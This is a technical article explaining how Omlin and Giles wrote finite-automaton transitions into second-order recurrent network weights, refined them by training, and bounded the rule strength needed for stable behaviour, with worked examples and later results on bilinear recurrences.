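# Inserting and refining finite-state rules in second-order recurrent networks

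## Finite automata, second-order networks and the reason for inserting rules

Rule insertion builds partial knowledge of a task into a neural network before training begins. A neural network consists of simple numerical units, called neurons, and each connection between them has an adjustable number called a weight. Ordinary training starts from small random weights and adjusts all of them to fit examples. With rule insertion, someone who already knows part of the solution sets some of the weights to encode it, and the network learns the rest from the examples. Between 1992 and 1996, Christian Omlin and C. Lee Giles of the NEC Research Institute in Princeton developed such a method for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and feed their own outputs back as inputs at the next step. Their rules were the transitions of finite automata, and their examples were strings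 of symbols labelled as correct or incorrect. After training, they converted the network back into an automaton to check how each inserted rule had fared.

### Automata and regular languages

A formal language is a set of strings over some alphabet, for instance all binary strings that end in 1. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) classifies strings by whether they belong to such a set. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, define a DFA by an alphabet, a finite set of states, a start state, a subset of accepting states, and a function δ that gives exactly one next state for each pair of state and symbol. The automaton begins in the start state and makes one transition for each symbol it reads. It accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state and rejects it otherwise.

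A language is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly its strings. Regular languages form the smallest class in the Chomsky hierarchy, the standard ranking of formal languages by complexity. A finite automaton has limited memory because its number of states is fixed. It cannot check that a string has as many 0s as 1s, for example, because the count it would have to keep has no upper bound.

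Each entry δ(q_j, a_k) = q_i is a transition. It specifies that the automaton moves from state q_j to state q_i when it reads symbol a_k. The literature on rule insertion also calls a transition a rule. An automaton with n states and m symbols has n times m rules.

One example is the language of binary strings that do not contain 000. Its automaton only needs to track how many consecutive 0s it has just read, up to three.

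| State | The string so far | On 0 | On 1 | Verdict if the string ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | does not end in 0 | B | A | accept |
| B | ends in exactly one 0 | C | A | accept |
| C | ends in exactly two 0s | D | A | accept |
| D | has contained 000 | D | D | reject |

On the string 1001, the automaton goes from A to A, B, C and back to A, and accepts. On 10001, it goes from A to A, B, C and D, then stays in D because later symbols cannot remove the three 0s. The automaton has eight transitions.

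Masaru Tomita chose the example language in 1982 as one of seven for testing programs that infer automata from examples, and it became a standard problem for recurrent networks. Omlin and Giles (1996) use it to illustrate their definitions in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*. It is the fourth language ("not more than 2 0's in a row") in the list that Watrous and Kuhn took from Tomita in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*. Of the 2,047 binary strings with ten symbols or fewer, 1,103 belong to the language.

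### The second-order network

The network that Omlin and Giles used computes its next state from its present state and the incoming symbol:

S_i(t+1) = h(b_i + Σ_jk W_ijk S_j(t) I_k(t)), with h(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

S_i is the output of state neuron i, I_k is the value of input neuron k, and b_i is a bias, a constant added to the neuron's input. The logistic function h maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The network is called "second-order" because each weight multiplies a product of two signals, S_j I_k, whereas each weight in an ordinary first-order network multiplies a single signal.

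The network has one input neuron for each symbol of the alphabet. Each neuron has the value 1 when its symbol arrives and 0 otherwise, so most terms in the sum are zero at every step. A network for binary strings therefore amounts to two tables of weights, one for 0 and one for 1, and the incoming symbol determines which table acts on the current state.

This makes the network correspond very closely to an automaton. Suppose that four state neurons stand for A, B, C and D, and that the neuron for C has an output near 1 while the others are near 0. A neuron's signal is high if its output is above 0.5 and low otherwise. When a 0 arrives, the only product that isn't near 0 is the one between the neuron for C and the input neuron for 0. The weights on that product determine the next state, and if the one leading to D is large and positive, the neuron for D goes high. That weight approximately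 encodes the rule "from C on 0 go to D". The network accepts a string if a fifth neuron, the response neuron S_0, is above 0.5 at the end of the string. With five neurons and two symbols, the network for the example has 50 weights and 5 biases.

A first-order network lacks this correspondence because it adds the contribution of the state to the contribution of the symbol, and a sum cannot represent the transitions of some automata when each state has its own neuron. One example is the two-state automaton that tracks whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The neuron for "even" must go high on (even, 0) and (odd, 1) and stay low on (even, 1) and (odd, 0). Both pairs of cases contain the same four contributions, so their totals are equal, and no choice of weights can put both cases in the first pair above a threshold and both in the second below it. First-order networks can avoid this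 problem by using extra neurons or coding the states differently. In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues report from preliminary experiments that first-order networks also converged less often and more slowly than second-order ones.

Using one neuron per state is convenient for inserting rules, but training from random weights need not produce this arrangement. Giles and colleagues trained two networks with only six state neurons on a ten-state automaton, and one of them learned its training strings. In such a network, an automaton state corresponds to a pattern across several neurons, and no single weight represents a rule.

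### Training from strings alone

Standard training, without inserted rules, uses only labelled strings. After the network reads a whole string, the error is half the squared difference between the response neuron's final value and the target, which is 1 for a string in the language and 0 for one outside it. Each weight then changes slightly in the direction that reduces this error.

To find that direction, Giles and colleagues used real-time recurrent learning, a method of Williams and Zipser, which carries derivatives forward while the string goes by. For every neuron S_i and every weight W_lmn the procedure keeps a running figure for how much a small change in the weight would change the neuron's output:

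∂S_i(t+1)/∂W_lmn = h′ · [ 1(i=l) S_m(t) I_n(t) + Σ_jk W_ijk I_k(t) ∂S_j(t)/∂W_lmn ]

Here h′ is the slope of the logistic function at the neuron's current input. The first term in the brackets is the weight's direct effect at this step, and the factor 1(i=l) makes it zero unless the weight feeds neuron i. The second term carries forward the weight's effect on the previous state. All the derivatives start at zero. At the end of the string, W_lmn changes by α · (target − S_0) · ∂S_0/∂W_lmn, where α is the learning rate. Even the small example network has 250 derivatives to update at every symbol. Watrous and Kuhn computed the same complete gradient by working backwards through the string. They thought it mattered that the gradient was complete, because an earlier attempt with a truncated gradient had induced none of Tomita's languages.

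The update formula applies equally to weights that someone set on purpose and weights that began at random. It changes either kind whenever doing so lowers the error.

The order of the training examples matters a good deal. Omlin and Giles start from a small working set of the shortest strings. In the version that Giles and colleagues describe, the network trains on its initial set until it classifies every string correctly or has made 1,000 passes. The procedure then adds ten misclassified strings from the rest of the training data and starts another round, up to about twenty rounds. Adding only a few strings at a time keeps the misclassified ones from pulling the weights too far towards a poor solution. In their experiments, training in alphabetical order, with equal numbers of accepted and rejected strings, was much faster than training in random order and converged more often.

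Short strings help because the only feedback on a string is a single accept-or-reject label at its end. If the network wrongly accepts a string of fifteen symbols, any of fifteen steps may be at fault, while a mistake on 000 involves only three. Giles and colleagues similarly call this task harder than predicting the next symbol, where some feedback comes at every position.

### Why long strings go wrong

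A network that classifies all its training strings correctly can still fail on longer ones, and tends to do so more often as the strings grow. Omlin and Giles attribute this to feedback combined with the logistic function. The function never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a network that should be in state C is in a mixture of states, mostly C with a little of B and D, and this mixture is the input to the next step.

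The network equation shows how fast this can happen. Suppose a neuron should stay high for as long as 1s keep arriving, and it has a weight of 3 from itself and a bias of −1.5. Starting from 1, its output falls to 0.82, 0.72, 0.66 and 0.62, and reaches 0.52 after ten steps. The signal is still clearly high after four symbols, but after fifty there is almost no margin left, and stray signals from other neurons can push it low. Training may not fix this, because the error is measured only on the training strings. If those strings are short, weights that keep the states distinct for ten steps can give a low error even if the states become indistinguishable by step thirty.

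Watrous and Kuhn found a clear case of this drift with Tomita's simplest language, strings that contain only 1s. One of their networks made no mistakes on strings of up to 15 symbols. On a string of 100 ones, its hidden units began to oscillate after about the thirtieth symbol, and its output sank to near zero. A second network, which differed only in its random starting weights, held its output steady for all 100, so training does not always produce the drift. Manolios and Fanelli (1994), in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, observe that with enough training time a network can become a true finite automaton, because its dynamics settle onto stable points. However, training from examples does not guarantee this, and it is hard to tell in advance how long a string a given trained network can classify correctly.

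### Partial and mistaken knowledge

Training examples can also lack information the network needs. Watrous and Kuhn trained one network for the no-000 language on roughly a tenth of the strings of up to ten symbols, and it learned to classify all but three of the 2,047 clearly and correctly. Two of the failures were 000 and 1000, which it accepted and which were not in its training data. The missing information was just one of the eight transitions, the one from C to D on a 0, but ordinary training gives someone who knows that transition no way to supply it.

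Omlin and Giles consider the case where someone knows some of an automaton's transitions, possibly with errors, and also has a set of labelled strings. They ask how a network can start from this partial knowledge, learn the remaining transitions from the strings, and correct the ones that the strings contradict. One practical motive is that inferring an unknown regular grammar from labelled strings alone is, as Giles and colleagues note, an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast in every case. Any correct rule supplied at the start shrinks the search.

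Correcting a false rule depends on the training data as much as on the network. Suppose the automaton for the example is written down correctly except that D goes to A on a 1. The faulty automaton then keeps no record of the three 0s once a 1 arrives. It still rejects 000, 1000 and 0000, as it should. Among strings of up to four symbols, only 0001 exposes the mistake, because the faulty automaton accepts it and the correct one rejects it. If the training set lacks 0001 and any longer string of the same kind, it produces no error that would lead gradient descent to change the rule.

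Omlin and Giles proposed a cyclical method. They write each known transition into at most three weights, called programmed weights, and leave the others, called free weights, at small random values. Training may change both kinds. Omlin and Giles wanted as few programmed weights as possible, so that plenty of unbiased ones remained for whatever the rules left out or got wrong. Next they train the network on labelled strings, as described above, and extract an automaton from the trained network's activations. Finally they compare the extracted transitions with the inserted ones. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Rule revision with recurrent neural networks*, call this comparison rule revision. They could also insert the extracted rules into a new network and repeat the cycle.

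Other groups used the same general scheme. Shavlik (1992), in *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, reviewed the work of several of them under the headings of insertion, refinement and extraction. Much of that work was on feedforward networks, which have no feedback and no memory of earlier inputs. *The Connectionist Scientist Game* describes a similar loop, in which condition-action rules extracted from a network go back into it as hypotheses to test. Because Omlin and Giles worked with automata, they had an unusually exact target and could check whether each inserted rule was in the extracted automaton.

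### The order of the papers

The publication dates are a poor guide to the order of the work. The two 1992 papers are about training speed. Omlin and Giles (1992), in *Training Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hints*, reported at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that even weak hints seemed to shorten training by an order of magnitude. Giles and Omlin (1992) presented similar results in *Inserting rules into recurrent neural networks*, at an IEEE workshop on signal processing that opened in Denmark on 31 August. *Rule refinement with recurrent neural networks*, a 1993 paper for the IEEE International Conference on Neural Networks (ICNN), is about wrong rules. Giles and Omlin (1993) covered all the steps together in *Extraction, Insertion and Refinement of Symbolic Rules in Dynamically Driven Recurrent Neural Networks*, published in the journal *Connection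 Science*.

Three journal papers followed in 1996, all after delays. *Neural Networks* received the manuscript on extraction in August 1992 and accepted it in June 1995. The paper on rule revision, in *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering*, seems to have been accepted by 1993, under the title "Rule checking with recurrent neural networks". The third, in the *Journal of the ACM*, proves how large the programmed weights must be for a network to follow its automaton on strings of any length. Omlin and Giles had issued a version of it as a technical report in 1994, but even that came after the first experiments with inserted rules.

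## How a known transition is written into the weights

To insert a transition δ(q_j, a_k) = q_i, Omlin and Giles pick out the few second-order weights whose indices match it and set each to +H or −H, where H is the rule strength.

### The encoding rules

With one neuron for each state and the response neuron S_0, the settings are:

- W_ijk = +H, from the current state's neuron to the next state's neuron.
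- W_jjk = −H, from the current state's neuron to itself. If the transition is a self-loop, so that q_i and q_j are the same state, this weight is +H instead.
- W_0jk = +H if q_i is an accepting state and −H if it is a rejecting state.
- b = −H/2, for the bias of every neuron.

All three weights multiply the same product, S_j I_k, so the rule has almost no effect unless the automaton is in state q_j and reads the symbol a_k.

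The bias makes neurons low by default. When no rule drives a neuron, its net input is −H/2, which keeps its output below 0.5. One weight of +H on an active product raises the net input to +H/2 and makes the neuron high. The two values are equally far from zero, so high and low signals start with the same margin.

The weight W_jjk switches the old state off. In an error-free step the bias alone would do this, but the extra −H lowers the neuron's net input to −3H/2, which lets it tolerate more stray positive input from other neurons. But when the automaton is about to enter q_j on the same symbol, the neuron's own leftover output, multiplied by −H, slightly weakens the rising signal. Omlin and Giles include this effect in the technical-report version of their proof, in the worst case for a neuron that has to go from low to high.

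The response neuron takes the old state and the incoming symbol as input, as the next state's neuron does, so the network computes the string's classification in the same step as the new state. If the response neuron took its input from the new state's neuron instead, the classification would come one step late, after the string had ended.

Before the network reads the first symbol, the start state's neuron has the value 1 and the other state neurons have the value 0. S_0 starts at 1 if the start state accepts and at 0 if it rejects, which determines whether the network accepts the empty string.

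### One step of the example

In the automaton for strings without 000, state B goes to state C on a 0. W(C, B, 0) is the weight into C from B on symbol 0. The rule sets W(C, B, 0) = +H and W(B, B, 0) = −H. It also sets W(S_0, B, 0) = +H because C is an accepting state.

Let H be 8, so that every bias is −4. Suppose the network is exactly in state B, so the neuron for B has the value 1 and those for A, C and D have the value 0. When a 0 arrives, the only active product is S_B I_0, which equals 1.

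| Neuron | Weight on S_B I_0 | Net input | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | +8 | −4 + 8 = 4 | 0.982 |
| Response neuron S_0 | +8 | −4 + 8 = 4 | 0.982 |
| B | −8 | −4 − 8 = −12 | 0.000006 |
| A | 0 | −4 | 0.018 |
| D | 0 | −4 | 0.018 |

The neuron for C is now high, the other state neurons are low, and the network would accept if the string ended here.

The next step no longer starts from exact values. If all eight transitions are in the weights and another 0 arrives, D receives 8 × 0.982 from C and 8 × 0.018 from itself, minus the bias of 4, so its net input is again 4 and its output 0.982. The response neuron falls almost to 0, so the network rejects the string, as it should after three 0s. The neuron for B outputs 0.021 rather than 0.018 because the leftover signal in A passes through the rule from A to B. Whether these leftover signals stay small over a long string depends on H.

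### The weights for the whole automaton

Inserting all eight transitions gives these settings:

| Transition | Weight into the next state | Weight from the current state to itself | Weight into S_0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on 0 → B | +H | −H | +H |
| A on 1 → A | same as the self-weight | +H | +H |
| B on 0 → C | +H | −H | +H |
| B on 1 → A | +H | −H | +H |
| C on 0 → D | +H | −H | −H |
| C on 1 → A | +H | −H | +H |
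| D on 0 → D | same as the self-weight | +H | −H |
| D on 1 → D | same as the self-weight | +H | −H |

The five transitions that change the state take three weights each. The three self-loops take two each, because the current and next states share a neuron. That makes 21 programmed weights out of the network's 50. Of the other 29, ten lead out of the response neuron, which no rule uses as a source. The remaining 19 connect state neurons for which the automaton has no matching transition.

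Each transition needs at most three programmed weights, however large the automaton. The product S_j I_k feeds every neuron, but the bias already keeps most of them low, so the weights to those neurons don't need programming. An automaton with n states and m symbols therefore needs at most 3mn programmed weights, while a fully connected network has m(n + 1)² second-order weights. For 100 states and two symbols, that is at most 600 out of 20,402, or about 3 per cent. If the automaton is complete and no training will follow, Omlin and Giles leave the unprogrammed weights at zero, which makes the network sparse.

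### Inserting only some of the rules

When only some transitions are known, the same settings apply to those transitions, and every other weight starts at a small random value. Suppose the only known transition is from C to D on a 0. The rule sets W(D, C, 0) to +H and both W(C, C, 0) and W(S_0, C, 0) to −H, and leaves the other 47 weights at their random starting values. In their diagram of a single inserted transition, Omlin and Giles also set the biases of the neurons involved, here C, D and S_0, to −H/2.

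This rule alone barely affects the untrained network, because it specifies where to go from C but no weight yet brings the network to C. If the network starts in A, a run of 0s leaves the neuron for C near 0.018, its default output at H = 8. The inserted rule can provide the last step only after training finds weights that lead to C.

A connected chain of rules works without training. The transitions from A to B, from B to C and from C to D, all on a 0, program nine weights and leave 41 free. If every bias is −4, the untrained network accepts 0 and 00 and rejects 000. It also correctly rejects 0000, but only because it has no rule for D, so all its neurons drop to the low default. It wrongly rejects the string 1 because no rule covers that either. A low response neuron means "reject", so a network with these biases tends to reject whatever its rules do not cover, and training has to work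 against that tendency for every missing transition that ends in an accepting state.

When the whole automaton is known, the encoding uses n state neurons and one response neuron. If the number of states is unknown, the known rules give only a lower bound, because each state they mention needs a neuron. The number of spare neurons for the unmentioned states has to be guessed. The number of weights grows with the square of the number of neurons, so a sixth neuron in the example would raise the total from 50 to 72. With too few neurons, training has to represent several states as patterns over shared neurons. These may include neurons that already carry rules, so that a programmed neuron no longer represents its intended state.

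The rules must also name states consistently. "B goes to C on a 0" and "C goes to D on a 0" form a chain only if C is the same state in both. Someone who knows only that no string containing 000 is acceptable must first turn this fact into states and transitions.

### Leaving room to correct a wrong rule

Suppose the inserted automaton contains the mistake described earlier, in which D goes to A on a 1. With H = 8, the faulty rule sets W(A, D, 1) to +8, W(D, D, 1) to −8 and W(S_0, D, 1) to +8. In the correct automaton, D goes to itself and rejects. To take that step correctly from exact values, the network needs a self-weight for D above 4, a rise of more than 12. The other two weights must fall below 4, a change of more than 4 each. The false rule therefore leaves training further from a solution than no rule would. Without it, free weights near zero would already satisfy two of the three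 conditions, and the self-weight would need to rise by only about 4.

All three weights act on the product S_D I_1, so neither the damage nor its repair directly alters the other seven rules.

A denser encoding could set a weight of −H from each active product to every neuron that should stay low. This would widen the margins but program 40 of the 50 weights in the example, leaving far fewer of the unbiased weights that Omlin and Giles wanted to keep for corrections. Their preference is a reason for the design rather than a measured advantage. Testing it would require inserting the same faulty automaton with both encodings and comparing how often training repairs it.

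### Why the product suits the task

In a second-order network, each pair of state and symbol has its own product, so no two rules use the same weight. Adding, omitting or changing a rule therefore doesn't require rewriting the others. A first-order network, which adds separate contributions from the state and the symbol, does not allow this even for the example automaton.

In a first-order network whose neurons switch on above a fixed threshold, inserting two correct transitions can create a false third one. To insert "C on 0 goes to D", the natural choice is to give neuron D a weight of 1 from C, a weight of 1 from the input for 0, and a threshold of 1.5, so that both signals must be present. The rule "D on 1 goes to D" similarly needs weights of 1 from D and from the input for 1. But C and the input for 1 then also add up to 2, so the network follows the false rule "C on 1 goes to D".

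A first-order network can still represent this automaton. With a weight of 2 from D, 1 from C, 1 from the input for 0 and none from the input for 1, the neuron for D goes high in exactly the right cases. But finding these weights requires looking at all the transitions into D together, which is impossible when some are unknown.

For other automata, no joint choice of weights works either. In *First-Order Versus Second-Order Single-Layer Recurrent Neural Networks*, Goudreau, Giles and colleagues (1994) compared the two designs for neurons with a hard threshold, whose output jumps between two values. They proved that single-layer second-order networks can represent every automaton that single-layer first-order networks can, and some that single-layer first-order networks cannot. A first-order network with added feedforward output layers can implement any finite-state recognizer, but only with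 state-splitting, which divides a state into two equivalent ones.

Splitting states helps, for example, with the automaton that tracks whether the number of 1s is even or odd. Each state gets two copies, one for arrival on a 0 and one for arrival on a 1. The neuron for "odd, reached on a 1" must go high when the previous state was either copy of "even" and the symbol is 1. A weight of 1 from each copy of "even", a weight of 1 from the input for 1 and a threshold of 1.5 are enough, because only one copy is high at a time. The other three neurons work the same way. An output neuron then combines the two copies of "odd" into one answer. The network now needs four state neurons instead of two, and none of them alone represents a state of the original automaton. Frasconi and colleagues also had to add states to the automaton in their first-order encoding, which dates from the same years.

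Adding layers does not always make up for the missing product. Lizaire, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs*, studied deep recurrent networks that are linear from one time step to the next and apply nonlinear functions only between layers. They proved that a single-layer second-order network can compute some functions requiring state tracking that no such deep network can. Their result does not cover networks like those of Goudreau and colleagues, which apply a nonlinear function at every time step.

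### Recent measurements of multiplicative transitions

Many recent sequence models use linear recurrence because it is easy to compute in parallel. This has renewed interest in how a network can track the state of an automaton, and some researchers have returned to products of state and input, now usually under the name "bilinear". Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025), in *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*, use the update

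h_i(t) = Σ_jk W_ijk x_k(t) h_j(t−1),

which is the second-order equation without the bias and the logistic function. They prove that it can simulate any finite-state machine by setting W_ijk to 1 if δ(q_j, a_k) = q_i and to 0 otherwise. This is the weight table of Omlin and Giles with H replaced by 1. It needs no weight to switch the old state off, because the linear update carries nothing over unless a weight does so. It also needs no margin between high and low, since a table of 0s and 1s maps an exact state to another exact state.

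Ebrahimi and Memisevic trained their networks from small random weights instead of inserting these tables. The training sequences had 2 to 10 symbols, and the test sequences had 500. One task was to simulate a randomly generated state machine with as many symbols as states. The scores below are for the test sequences, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The LSTM is a widely used recurrent network with gates that control its memory, the simple RNN is a first-order recurrent network, and Mamba is a linear recurrent model.

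| Model | 10 states | 25 states | 50 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LSTM | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Simple RNN | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Mamba, two layers | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

These failures have more than one cause. With 25 states, the LSTM was perfect at the training lengths and lost accuracy only on longer sequences. With 50 states, it scored 0.30 even at the training lengths, so it had not learned the machine. The bilinear network learned every machine and kept its accuracy at fifty times the longest training length.

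Its main drawback is the size of the full table, which has about 16.8 million weights for 256 state components and 256 input components. Ebrahimi and Memisevic tried a compressed version that builds the table from a limited number of simpler factors. With 50 states, it scored 0.01 on the long sequences with 256 factors, 0.78 with 1,024, and 1.00 only with 2,048. A more restricted version with fewer weights lets each symbol rescale every component of the state separately. Without additive terms, the result then depends on how often each symbol has occurred but not on the order. Such a network could not learn the example language, because 0010 and 0001 contain the same symbols and only the first is acceptable.

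This restricted network can still track parity. A component that changes sign on every 1 and keeps its sign on every 0 records whether the number of 1s is even. Among n components with random multipliers, at least one behaves like this with probability 1 − (3/4)^n. Ebrahimi and Memisevic trained only the output layer of such a random network on two strings and obtained perfect accuracy on strings of 400 symbols.

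In some experiments, additive terms reduced a network restricted to rotations from near-perfect scores to about chance on modular addition, but made no difference to the full bilinear network. This result therefore does not count against the biases Omlin and Giles use, since their networks have a full table of products and need the bias to set the threshold of the logistic function.

*The Automaton Underneath* (Howe, 2026) examines the additive term more closely and also tests what training does to a solution written into the weights by hand. Howe's networks are linear, and each symbol selects a series of reflections to apply to the state. The standard version also adds a learned vector for each symbol, which is the additive term. In one task, the networks tracked the position of one item among five as a swap and a five-way rotation rearranged them. Howe trained the networks on sequences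 of 32 symbols. At position 512, the standard networks had a median accuracy of 0.20, no better than guessing, while networks without the additive term reached 1.00.

Howe then constructed an exact solution by hand, with the additive weights at zero, and trained the network from there. The additive term grew, and accuracy at position 512 fell from 1.00 to 0.23. Control networks without the term stayed at 1.00. When he set the additive weights back to zero after training, the accuracy returned, so the reflections still encoded the automaton. He thinks training favours larger outputs because they make the network's predictions more confident, and only the additive term can produce them, since reflections cannot lengthen the state vector. A network with logistic neurons cannot make its predictions more confident in this way, because its outputs cannot exceed 1.

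The study is a single-author preprint on one family of networks, with five runs in each main condition. Removing the additive term did not always help. On counting modulo 3, median accuracy stayed at 0.34, about chance. Howe also cites a different architecture that has an additive term and still tracks the same five-item permutations exactly.

A nonlinear function in the recurrence may also help. In *M²RNN*, Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained several networks to track permutations of three items on sequences of 128 symbols. A linear network built from two reflections per symbol was nearly perfect up to length 256 but failed on longer sequences. Their own nonlinear network and a GRU, a gated network similar to the LSTM, both stayed at least 99.5 per cent accurate up to length 512. Howe's reference GRU also kept its accuracy on the long sequences in his tasks.

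## How strong the inserted weights must be

A network with correctly programmed weights can still give wrong answers if H is too small, because the leftover signals from each step build up over a long string instead of dying out.

### One neuron that feeds itself

The simplest case is the neuron for D while 1s keep arriving. Its only nonzero weight on that symbol is +H from itself, so if its output is x, its net input is Hx − H/2 and its next output is given by the map

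x → 1/(1 + e^(H(1/2 − x))).

A fixed point is a value that the map leaves unchanged. x = 0.5 is always a fixed point because the exponent is zero there. The slope of the map is H times y(1 − y), where y is the new output. The slope is largest at x = 0.5, where it equals H/4, so each step multiplies a small distance from 0.5 by about H/4.

If H is below 4, that distance shrinks from every starting value, and high and low signals both end at 0.5. The neuron described earlier, which faded from 1 to 0.52 in ten steps, followed this map with a weight of H = 3. At exactly H = 4, the fading is much slower, but the output still falls to about 0.52 after a thousand symbols.

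Above 4, the slope at 0.5 exceeds 1, so 0.5 becomes unstable and two stable fixed points appear at equal distances above and below it. An output that starts above 0.5 moves towards the upper point, and one that starts below 0.5 moves towards the lower point.

| H | Slope at 0.5 | Low fixed point | High fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | none | none |
| 4.1 | 1.025 | 0.366 | 0.634 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.145 | 0.855 |
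| 6 | 1.5 | 0.071 | 0.929 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.021 | 0.979 |

The map is increasing, so outputs approach their fixed point without overshooting it. At H = 8, a neuron that starts at 1 therefore stays above 0.979 for strings of any length.

### Leftover signals from other neurons

Most neurons also receive leftover signals from neurons that should be silent. In the example, A, B and C all go to A on a 1, so three weights of +H lead into the neuron for A on that symbol. Suppose the automaton is in D and 1s keep arriving. The neuron for A should stay low, but its net input is −H/2 + H(S_A + S_B + S_C). If all three leftovers have the same value x, the map becomes

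x → 1/(1 + e^(H(1/2 − 3x))).

At H = 8 this map has no low fixed point. A signal that starts at 0.018 creeps upwards and ends near 1.

For the general case, let d be the largest number of states that go to the same state on the same symbol, and replace the 3 with d. Solving for the value of H that makes x a fixed point gives

H = 2 ln((1 − x)/x) / (1 − 2dx).

The threshold is the smallest H that this formula gives for x between 0 and 1/(2d). For any smaller H, no low fixed point exists. At the threshold, the curve just touches the line y = x, so its slope there, dHx(1 − x), equals 1.

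| d | Threshold for H | Low signal at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 7.18 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 8.36 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 9.14 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 11.47 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 0.0006 |

The threshold grows roughly with the logarithm of d, by about 5 for every tenfold increase in d. The number of states, n, affects the threshold only by limiting d. In the worst case, all states go to the same state on one symbol, and d equals n.

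H must also be large enough to keep high signals high. When the automaton enters a new state, that state's neuron receives +H times the old state's signal g, but also −H times its own leftover signal f, because of the weight that switches states off. Its next output is 1/(1 + e^(H(1/2 − g + f))). For d of 2 or more, an H above the threshold in the table is enough to keep this output high. For d = 1, H has to be about 6.0 instead of 4.

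An automaton that counts 1s modulo 3 shows the difference. It has three states, and each 1 moves it to the next state in a cycle, so d is 1. At H = 5, the neuron for the current state outputs 0.92, 0.85, 0.77, 0.68, 0.56 and 0.41 after the first six 1s. By the sixth, no neuron is high and the count is lost. Omlin and Giles conclude that any H above 4 is large enough for networks up to some size, but at H = 5 that size is below three states.

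Real networks can usually keep low signals low with a smaller H than the thresholds require, because the leftover signals are seldom all at their worst at the same time. When the input is 1, nothing leads into B or C except their own weights of −H, so both drop to about 0.016 at H = 8. The neuron for A then stays low, settling at 0.029, even though H is below the worst-case threshold of 8.36. With B and C reset in this way, the neuron for A stays low through any number of consecutive 1s if H is above about 6.1.

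At H = 5, the network can be in two states at once. On the string 00011111, the neuron for A rises above 0.5 at the fifth 1 while the neuron for D is still high. The network nevertheless rejects the string correctly, because the response neuron receives +H from A and −H from D, which nearly cancel, so its negative bias determines the output. Correct answers on test strings are therefore weak evidence that the network's states are intact.

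### The theorem and its weak points

The theorem in the *Journal of the ACM* applies to a complete automaton with n states and m symbols. Omlin and Giles assume that every unprogrammed weight is zero and that the network starts from exact values. In the worst case, each neuron receives leftovers from all n state neurons. Let f and g be the low and high fixed points under these conditions, and let f₀ and g₀ be the unstable points that separate low signals from high ones. The n + 1 neurons then keep their states distinct on strings of any length if

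1. f < (1/n)(1/2 + f₀/H),
2. g > 1/2 + f + g₀/H, and
3. H is above the thresholds for both low and high signals.

The proof is by induction on string length. Low signals start at 0 and never rise above f, and the high signal starts at 1 and never falls below g. A second version of the theorem uses d in place of n in the fixed-point maps, which permits a smaller H for most automata.

The first two conditions mistakenly compare a neuron's net input with an output value. In the 1994 report, Omlin and Giles required a low neuron's net input to be at most 1/2. But an output of 0.5 corresponds to a net input of 0, and a net input of 1/2 gives an output of 0.62. The journal version replaces 1/2 with the unstable fixed point, which is also an output value, and the terms f₀/H and g₀/H come from that comparison.

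The slip is harmless for the state neurons. A low fixed point always satisfies f < 1/(2n), since otherwise its net input would be zero or positive and its output would be at least 0.5. The first condition therefore follows from the third, and the second is slightly stricter than necessary.

The response neuron is a bigger problem because it sums the leftovers from all n states, however few transitions enter each one. Suppose only one state leads to acceptance on the symbol just read. The response neuron then receives +H from that state and −H times the leftover of every other state, so it goes high only if those leftovers total less than about 0.5. Omlin and Giles derive their condition by subtracting the inequality for accepted strings from the one for rejected strings. This cancels the bias and leaves a condition too weak to guarantee acceptance.

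With 100 states, d = 4 and H = 9.2, such an automaton meets the journal's conditions for the version with d. Yet each low neuron outputs at least 0.008, so these outputs add up to about 0.8 and the network rejects a string it should accept. In this worst case, H must exceed roughly 2 ln(2n), which is 10.6 for 100 states and 15.2 for 1,000. The version with n is safe, since its threshold for 100 states is already 16.9.

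In a companion paper, *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1994) noticed the same effect for very large random automata. They argue that as n goes to infinity, a finite H can keep the states apart, but correct classification requires H to go to infinity as well.

### A simpler and more general proof

Carrasco, Forcada and colleagues (2000), in *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines in Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Nets*, found a proof that doesn't depend on following signals to their fixed points. They choose an upper limit for low signals and a lower limit for high ones. Then they show that if every neuron is within its limit before a symbol arrives, every neuron is within its limit afterwards. With h for the logistic function, ε₀ for the low limit and ε₁ for the high one, two inequalities are enough:

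h(H(ε₁ − 1/2)) ≥ ε₁ and h(H(dε₀ − 1/2)) ≤ ε₀.

For d = 3, the smallest H that satisfies both is 8.36, with ε₀ = 0.042 and ε₁ = 0.983. The thresholds for low signals agree with those of Omlin and Giles, and Carrasco and colleagues tabulated them up to d = 10. The argument applies to any continuous, increasing activation function with positive, bounded outputs. It also applies to machines that produce an output at every step and to first-order networks with split states.

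Their encoding differs from the original in two ways. It has no weight of −H to switch the old state off, so for d = 1 the threshold really is 4. Its response neuron has weights of +H from states that lead to acceptance and zero from the others, so residual outputs from rejecting states cannot suppress a correct acceptance. Residual outputs from accepting states can still cause a false acceptance, and Carrasco and colleagues allow for this by letting d also count the states that lead to acceptance on one symbol. With 50 such states out of 100, the H guaranteed to work is about 15.3.

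A variant without biases gives every remaining weight the value −H. It needs an H of only 3.59 for four states, 4.86 for ten and 6.22 for thirty. The variant is close to the denser encoding considered earlier and leaves no free weights. Carrasco and colleagues looked for small values of H to make later training easier, since gradients vanish when neuron outputs are close to 0 or 1.

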